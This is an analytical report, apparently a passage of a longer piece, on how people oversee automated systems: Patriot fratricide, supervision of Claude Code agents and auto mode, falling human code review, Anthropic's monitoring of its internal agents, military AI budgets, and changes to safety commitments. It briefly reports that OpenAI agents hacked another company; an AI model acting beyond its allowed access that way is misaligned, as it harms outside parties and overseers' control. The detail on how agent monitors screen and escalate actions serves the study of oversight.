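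A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew checked for the signal that friendly aircraft send and found none. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Their battery was operating alone, without its usual voice and data links to headquarters, so they could not easily check with anyone who had more information.

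The board counted training and firing doctrine among the causes. Crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats instead of the ones they would meet in Iraq, and had done little to prepare for false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly described the Patriot's operating procedure in the war as largely automatic and said training had taught operators to trust the software.

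The Patriot crew's deadline was partly real, unlike the one in Gaza. A real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew within about a minute, and that danger came from enemy weapons, though not from enemy automation. But the procedure suited a war with heavy missile attacks, and Iraq made few. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very small chance of misidentifying each one made a fatal mistake likely.

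The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. A short delay would probably have been enough to save the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

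## AI agents at work and how much people check them

Armies publish little about how carefully officers check a machine's proposals. Software companies have better records, because logs record both the actions of coding agents, which are AI agents that write, run and fix programs, and the clicks of the people supervising them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that customers' own agents take using the company's Claude models. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents therefore comes from programmers.

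### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command and each file change, but users could also switch to automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic attributes both changes to one shift in how people supervise the agent. New users who approve every action in advance have little reason to interrupt. As they gain experience, they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop.

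The interruptions are only weak evidence of careful monitoring. About 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so automatic approval may have risen partly because the remaining users trusted it more.

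The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over the period. But the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's releases of better models, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause.

Customers who built their own agents on Claude checked complex work less than simple work. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none.

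Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so delegating heavily doesn't necessarily mean that someone lacks expertise.

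### Approval fatigue

Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when one decision covers a whole task.

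Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

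| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both, if either could block it | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that the testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. Having a person approve everything as well would have added less than one percentage point.

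The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because the testers missed about 83% even near the start. Some may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have understood the commands. They also had nothing to lose, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully.

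The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic, which sells the product that did better, doesn't report how often the testers and the software blocked safe commands in this test. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as an option in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans in August. Anthropic said that users don't want interruptions, that agents can work for longer without them, and that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do. Many users had already stopped approving each step. By June, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without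 a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Auto mode added a check for users who had turned the prompts off.

### Checking each step or watching for trouble

A person who checks each step of an AI agent's work can stop a harmful action before it happens but has to read everything. Watching for trouble instead takes much less reading, but the person has to notice a problem soon enough to limit the damage. Suppose a coding agent tidies up a project by rewriting 40 files and deleting an old database. If one of the rewritten files contains a mistake, a test may reveal it an hour later, and the programmer can restore the earlier version. If the database held the only copy of the customer records, the programmer can't recover them. Approval in advance is worth the delay for the deletion but probably not for the 40 edits.

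Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by customers' agents were irreversible. If people had to approve only those, someone who now gets 1,000 approval prompts would get 8 and could review each one carefully. But this would work only if software could reliably identify the irreversible actions, and the 0.8% figure is itself Claude's estimate.

Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. That is a better test of oversight than counting approvals, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can tell from a log that someone approved an action, but not that someone was paying attention while the agent ran. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that let its agents work without stopping for approval.

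Agents get harder to monitor as people run more of them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who doesn't "want to sit there and click approve all the time". He usually opens three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams. He seems to save his attention for mistakes that would affect other people, but the software doesn't require other users to do the same.

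### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the shared code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer went from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. The company's total grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by having software do the reviewing:

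| Pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate both how much reviewers did and how much they missed. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

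He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and in the weeks after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures miss defects that appear later and code that is hard to maintain. Reviewers who read less of the code may also find fewer reasons to reverse changes.

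The company's demand for double the output, which appears to reflect competitive pressure, had a small direct effect, with output rising by only about 10% at the date of the announcement. Most of the increase came after each developer started using AI, and it grew with use until output had about doubled after nine months. The announcement mattered mainly because it prompted many developers to start. After removing company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a given developer's output by about 1.5. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

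They call their results an "upper envelope" because the conditions were unusually favourable. The company was young and enthusiastic about AI, set no limit on spending for AI tools, and had a lot of new code. AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant. An established bank with decades-old programs should therefore expect much smaller gains. But the results may not be an upper limit on the loss of human review, since a company with fewer reviewers to spare could lose more review for a smaller gain in output.

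Public code projects offer a wider but less detailed view. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. It reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. The rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, found that most changes made by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review.

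### How much of its own research Anthropic leaves to Claude

AI companies also use agents to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the share of lines added to the company's working software that it can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

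The share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of who is in charge. An engineer who writes one paragraph of instructions and receives 2,000 lines of code has written none of that code but may have made every important decision. Anthropic also acknowledges that counting lines exaggerates productivity. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but research staff surveyed in March estimated that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, going by the median response. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

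Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it has at the company He and colleagues studied. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so the software can find mistakes that skilled engineers missed.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index meant to measure control over research more directly. Its scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's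 AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the work measured was at level 5.

"Leads" therefore doesn't mean that Claude chose what to research. The jump from 1% to 26% may also make the change look faster than it was. If many tasks were just below the line between close direction and supervision, a modest improvement could move them all across it within a few months.

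Anthropic rated itself using internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and it acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. An outside evaluator could test how much the result depends on the rater by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's scores.

Other evidence suggests that people still step in often. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work, although they used Claude constantly. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). These figures are consistent with the index, because a person supervising a level 4 task may intervene several times.

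METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR added that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The absence of level 5 work therefore provides only limited reassurance.

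The scale of the work also limits how much of it people can see. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people, who relied on the software's ranking to select the records that most needed their attention. Employees also supervised the work they assigned, so people saw more than these 50 cases.

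### Competition, convenience or better machines

People may delegate more because checking is tedious, because agents make fewer mistakes, or because a competitor is moving faster. The usage data support the first two explanations more than the third.

Convenience is enough to explain why someone turns off a prompt they have approved many times, but there is also evidence that reliability matters. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, it is difficult to separate the effect of better models from that of users' growing experience. When He and colleagues tried, a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

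Competition could work through convenience and reliability instead of replacing them. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Part of that gap may exist because productive teams adopted it first, but a company that believes the figure still has a reason to copy its rivals. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode, so the companies that make agents may be competing to interrupt users less. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects companies to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure, but it doesn't measure how much such pressure has changed its own practice. Other concerns can also outweigh the pressure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its agents hacked another company.

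Anthropic suspects that the longest turns became shorter after mid-January partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, users gave the agent the most freedom when they had no rivals, which counts against competition as the main cause.

The three causes predict different patterns:

| Main cause | When people should check less | Where the change should be largest |
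|---|---|---|
| Convenience | As prompts become more frequent, or when turning them off becomes easier | Among everyone, including hobbyists |
| Better machines | After the error rate on a particular task falls | On the tasks that improved |
| Competition | After a rival gains ground, even if error rates stay the same | In companies with close rivals |

A company could test separately how a more reliable model and fewer prompts affect people's checking. It could give some teams a more reliable model with the same number of prompts, and others their current model with fewer prompts, then compare how often each team caught planted mistakes.

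Competition is harder to assign at random, but researchers could study what happens after a rival releases a product. Suppose humans review 80% of changes before the release, and the share then falls to 70% at companies that compete with the product and to 76% at similar companies that don't. The extra six-point drop would be evidence of competitive pressure. A new accounting program that threatens other makers of accounting software would be a cleaner test than a new coding tool, which both groups could buy and might check less because it works better. Researchers would need review records from dozens of companies, dated by week, and He and colleagues had access to records from only one company.

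## What states spend and build

Government budgets are dated, so researchers can check whether one state raises its spending after another does. The United States publishes detailed figures, but China and Russia keep much of their military spending on AI secret, so most of the evidence concerns American reactions. Budgets also show which machines an army wants to buy without showing how much its soldiers will delegate to them.

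### A parade in Beijing and a factory in Ohio

The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) describes what looks like a direct American reaction to Chinese drones designed to fly beside fighter jets. In September 2025, China displayed several models at a military parade in Beijing, with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un among the guests. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind China's and pushed American companies to do more. In March 2026, the defence company Anduril began making a similar-looking drone, the Fury, at a new factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

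The parade and the factory are public, but the claim that they are linked comes from unnamed officials. Three defence and intelligence officials described the Pentagon's conclusion, and one defence official said the early start was part of an effort to close the gap with China. They may be right, but officials who want more money for drones have a reason to say that China is ahead.

The parade also can't explain why the Fury exists, because the decisions to build it came earlier. In April 2024, the US Air Force chose Anduril as one of two companies to build its first such drones, and Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. At most, the parade brought production forward by three months. Worry about China may have influenced the earlier decisions too.

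Congress did not treat the gap as an emergency. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $2.58 billion for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the programme that includes the Fury. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that the House voted to authorise $2.44 billion, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.54 billion, and the Senate Armed Services Committee supported the full request. House appropriators did exceed the request for Black Hawk helicopters, an older aircraft with a crew, raising funding from about $70 million to $690 million.

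### From Replicator to a new command

The Pentagon launched its Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, presented it as an answer to China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and people. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) later absorbed Replicator, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*.

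| Programme | Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 2025 | $500 million | Requested |
| DAWG | 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| Drone Dominance, the plan DAWG would run | 2027 | $53.6 billion | Requested, not enacted |
| DAWG, in the House committee's bill | 2027 | $1 billion | Proposed, not enacted |

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives DAWG's 2027 request as $54.6 billion. The extra billion is probably regular funding, since the House Appropriations Committee put that amount in its bill. The article says the one-year increase appears to be the largest for any defence programme or office, and DefenseScoop (2026) calculated it at more than 24,000%.

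That percentage greatly exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's work on unmanned systems, including training and maintenance, much of which other offices used to fund. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion, which is $10.7 billion a year if spread evenly over all five. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon had asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, apparently the one for 2026. The two requests cover different categories, and the $10.7 billion would come on top of regular programmes such as the Fury, but spending would grow far less than 240-fold.

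Congress may never approve most of the money. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places the whole $53.6 billion in a separate $350 billion request. The Pentagon wants Congress to pass this request through reconciliation, which lets the majority party approve spending without the other party's votes. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that passage looked increasingly unlikely before Democrats take control of Congress in January. By the end of the month, Republicans did not expect the bill to pass, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

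Some of the opposition is to the funding method rather than the drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress requires steady annual funding, not just "one-time infusions of cash". It adds that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of that law's defence money. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation items into their regular bill.

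In October, Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion as a one-time investment in autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, notes that the budget documents don't show whether this is the same money as the $53.6 billion. The two probably overlap, since the $53.6 billion also depends on reconciliation.

The Pentagon is reorganising for autonomous warfare. In June 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported a Senate proposal for a command led by a four-star general. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. An internal memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating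 this kind of command requires a law from Congress, but the memo says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if none is passed.

Officials have cited the war in Ukraine more than China's purchases to explain these plans. Hegseth said the war showed how quickly armies must adapt, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with cheap drones. An army can learn from another country's war without reacting to a rival's purchases, although it may be more eager to learn if it expects to fight that rival.

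### How much of the drone money buys autonomy

The $53.6 billion request covers much more than machines that make decisions:

| Part of the request | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems for air, land and sea | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defences against enemy drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Storing, moving and supplying the systems | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software and controls that let them work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
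| Personnel, training and exercises | $4.3 billion | 8% |

The $4.5 billion is the part most directly concerned with delegation. It would support "intent-based tasking", in which an operator states a goal and the software works out how to achieve it. For example, an officer might order ten drones to watch a road, and the software would decide which drone covers each stretch. It is unclear from the budget document whether the choice of targets would stay entirely with the officer or whether this is a step toward drones that choose their own.

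Buying many drones can also create more work for people. The $4.3 billion would help train operators, planners and commanders, and the Army already has a specialist career for warrant officers who teach soldiers to use robots. A separate Army initiative would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. One pilot can use many one-way attack drones in turn, because each flies only once. If every drone needed its own pilot, the Army would have to train far more people or let software do more of the flying.

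Plans are also far ahead of deliveries for some systems. Hegseth has spoken of buying attack drones by the million. Defense Daily reports that by November 2026 the Army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", drones that troops launch from aircraft or vehicles, to 11 divisions and three other units.

### China

China publishes a total defence budget but no separate figure for military AI. The official budget rose by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and many foreign analysts think it leaves out some military spending.

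In 2021, researchers at CSET used contracts from the previous year to estimate that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, which they thought was roughly comparable to American spending. The estimate is now old, and it relied on contracts that the military had made public, so secret programmes could have made the true figure much higher. The Indian Express also cites researchers who consider the two countries' spending comparable, but gives no amount.

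At a 2016 air show in Zhuhai, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones together and showed an animated film of them destroying a missile launcher. The display demonstrated that the drones could fly in formation, but not that they could carry out such an attack. Two unnamed American officials told The Indian Express that China is now developing systems in which dozens of drones would coordinate attacks without human input. Development does not prove that such systems work or that commanders would use them that way.

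China has also drawn private companies into military work through a policy it calls "civil-military fusion". This makes its spending harder to count, because a company may develop drone software with its own money and sell it to both farmers and the army. US spending is also hard to count, because the government spreads AI funding across many programmes.

Xi Jinping said in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" toward military AI. Both statements are consistent with a large programme, but neither shows whether China increased its spending because of the United States.

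### Russia, India and Europe

In 2014, before most of the American programmes existed, Russian military planners aimed to make 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. Four years later, an unmanned armed vehicle that Russia tested in Syria lost its signal and missed its targets. The war in Ukraine has since pushed Russia toward drones with more autonomy, but a person still chooses the target for most of the Russian drones that analysts have described.

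From 2019, India's defence ministry set aside 1 billion rupees a year (then about $14 million) for military AI. That sum was far too small to match China's effort, even if other Indian programmes spent much more. Lists of countries "investing in military AI" can make very different programmes look alike.

France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming partly because they doubt the Trump administration's commitment to NATO, according to The Indian Express. Doubts about an ally can raise military spending just as fear of an enemy can. Some of the new money will buy drones and AI, but the overall increase is weak evidence of whether these countries are trying to match anyone's autonomous weapons.

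### Wingman aircraft, headsets and brain interfaces

Some military programmes aim to connect people and machines more closely instead of removing people. Wingman drones such as the Fury combine the two approaches. A pilot in a crewed jet gives the drone a task, such as scouting ahead or carrying extra missiles, and the drone flies itself. The Air Force has said that people will control decisions to use weapons.

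In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20 drone in flight, in a demonstration organised by the companies involved. It showed that the pilot could send commands, but not that a pilot in combat could supervise several drones at once. Defense Daily reported that in November 2026 the Air Force's chief of staff listed teamwork between the F-22 and Collaborative Combat Aircraft among the service's recent achievements, but the report gives no results.

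In earlier test flights in 2023, AI flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the AI-controlled aircraft didn't have to take over during the fights. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the trials, did not say which side won. If the drone flew well, the human pilot wouldn't have to steer it but would have to monitor a machine that seldom needs help. Bainbridge found that people are unreliable at this task.

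Headsets let individual soldiers work more closely with machines. In 2021, the US Army agreed to buy up to about 120,000 headsets from Microsoft for as much as $22 billion over ten years. The device combines data from several sensors and lays maps, thermal images and the positions of other soldiers over what the wearer sees, but the wearer still decides where to move and when to shoot.

In a 2022 trial of the early version, most soldiers reported symptoms such as headaches, eyestrain or nausea. In one live-fire exercise, they hit fewer targets and took longer than with their existing equipment. Congress refused most of the money for further purchases, and the Army ordered a redesign. In 2025, Anduril took over the programme and presented its own system, EagleEye, which is also meant to let soldiers direct drones. Poor results slowed the programme despite the military's wish to stay ahead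 of its rivals.

Brain-computer interfaces would let people operate machines without manual controls. Sensors record signals from the brain, and software translates them into commands. The software would have to interpret the person's intention correctly before the machine acted. In 2019, DARPA funded six teams to develop interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery, possibly to control drone swarms.

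The best-known demonstration is much more limited. By 2015, in research that DARPA funded, a paralysed volunteer had steered a simulated F-35 using electrodes implanted in her brain. The simulation did not involve an enemy, and few armies would perform brain surgery on healthy soldiers to replace a joystick. An interface could also make oversight worse if it acted on an impulse that the soldier would have reconsidered while reaching for a button. These projects are evidence that the military is interested in closer interaction, but not that competition has brought it into use.

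### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI accounted for roughly 1% of the US defence budget, which was one reason he preferred "adoption competition" to "arms race". He had also argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending had not grown fast enough to meet the usual definitions of an arms race.

Horowitz also objects to calling AI competition an arms race. He told The Indian Express that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that "we don't talk about an electricity arms race". Unlike a missile, which has one use, AI can sort photographs, plan repairs or guide missiles.

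The 2027 request seems to contradict Scharre's 1%, although the result depends on what counts as AI:

| What counts as AI | Amount requested | Share of the $1.45 trillion request |
|---|---|---|
| Items that the request labels as AI | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| Those items and the software for drones that work together | $53.4 billion | 3.7% |
| All "next generation technology and autonomy" | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

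All of this money is in the reconciliation request. If Congress rejects that request, the share could fall back toward 1%, though nobody can calculate it exactly while AI spending is spread across other programmes. The share in the 2026 request is closer to Scharre's figure. The Congressional Research Service puts that request at $961.6 billion in total, so $13 billion for autonomous systems would be about 1.4%.

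The request also supports Horowitz's comparison with electricity. Of the $48.9 billion labelled as AI, $46 billion would pay for computing infrastructure. The same computers could help choose targets or process invoices, so their cost is a poor measure of how many decisions the military plans to delegate.

Growth in total spending is the stronger argument for calling this an arms race. The Pentagon's request for 2027 is 44% higher than the amount enacted for 2026, far above the 10% a year, after inflation, that Wallace associated with arms races. But if Congress passed only the regular $1.1 trillion portion, the increase would be about 9% before inflation. China's announced growth of 7.2% is above Wallace's normal range of 4 to 5% but below 10%. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, and the published figures show such growth only in the American request, which Congress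 has not approved.

People who call this competition a race can argue that spending is the wrong measure. The Indian Express reports that American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factories, parades and weapons deals. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, says all three countries are building AI weapons as a deterrent. If one country changes its software because of what it learns about another, the two could be racing without spending much more.

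Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that arms-race dynamics are "already observable". They expect smaller wars to accelerate the competition, because armies test AI in them and others learn from the results. This fits what American officials say about Ukraine. But their paper relies on a qualitative review and does not measure how much one country's programme changed in response to another's.

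Official explanations also describe competition, but not with one particular opponent. The Pentagon's budget overview says some of its AI projects will help it "stay ahead of our adversaries". A document quoted by GovCIO Media justifies the drone funding by citing the threat from "near-peer competitors, rogue states and non-state actors". Spending to stop a militia's drones would be useful even if China had no drones.

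Overall, the evidence fits the term "competition" better than "arms race" in Wallace's sense. That could change quickly, because a single vote in Congress would decide whether American spending grows by about 9% or 44%.

### Why parallel growth does not prove a reaction

Even if both countries' budgets had risen sharply, cheaper drones or the lessons of Ukraine could be the reason. The classic model of an arms race separates such causes from a reaction to a rival. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist working between the world wars, assumed that a state's yearly change in military spending equals

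ky − ax + g.

Here x is the state's own spending and y is its rival's. k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, a measures how much the burden of its own spending holds it back, and g covers everything else, such as ambition or new technology. Two states can both spend more every year because g is large, even if k is zero and neither reacts to the other.

Suppose that states A and B each spend $10 billion on drones, and that both increase this by 20% a year. Perhaps each spends 20% more than its rival spent the year before. Or perhaps each spends 20% more than it spent itself. As long as the two budgets are equal, both rules produce exactly the same figures. They differ only after something unrelated to the rivalry interrupts one side's growth, such as a political dispute that freezes B's budget at $12 billion from the second year:

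| Year | B spends | A spends, if it reacts to B | A spends, if it follows its own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $12 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 3 | $12 billion | $14.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| 4 | $12 billion | $14.4 billion | $17.3 billion |

The American dispute over reconciliation could provide a test of this kind. If Congress rejects the $53.6 billion because of disagreements about the size of the budget and the war with Iran, its reasons will have little to do with China. Researchers could then check whether Chinese drone programmes slowed over the following years. But China might respond to what it expects the United States to build eventually rather than to one year's budget. Without Chinese figures for military AI, outsiders would also have to estimate any slowdown from contracts, factories and parades.

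## What AI companies did with their safety commitments

AI companies, unlike armies, publish rules about when they will slow down, and some of these rules mention competitors. These documents can therefore show whether a company says it changed a commitment because of its rivals.

Competition in AI is expensive and close. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks.

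An AI company that falls behind soon loses money. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. The company had also committed to spend at least $417 billion renting chips and servers, and it must pay this even if business is bad. It warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals with fewer limits.

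Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

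### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards for models that crossed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, which supports the idea of a race to the top.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer quoted an earlier passage under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

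Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes delay depend on competitors. An appendix covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
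| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model roughly as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic could choose to delay such a model if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, but the appendix does not commit it to doing so. Armstrong's model predicts the least safety when rivals are close, and the lead changes often, which suggests that rivals usually are close.

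Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic made the change in anticipation of this problem, acknowledging that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in an announcement the same day. It often couldn't determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results about how dangerous they were. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than safety. And one company alone may be unable to provide some safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.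 Rivalry explains only part of this, since the tests would be ambiguous even if Anthropic had no competitors.

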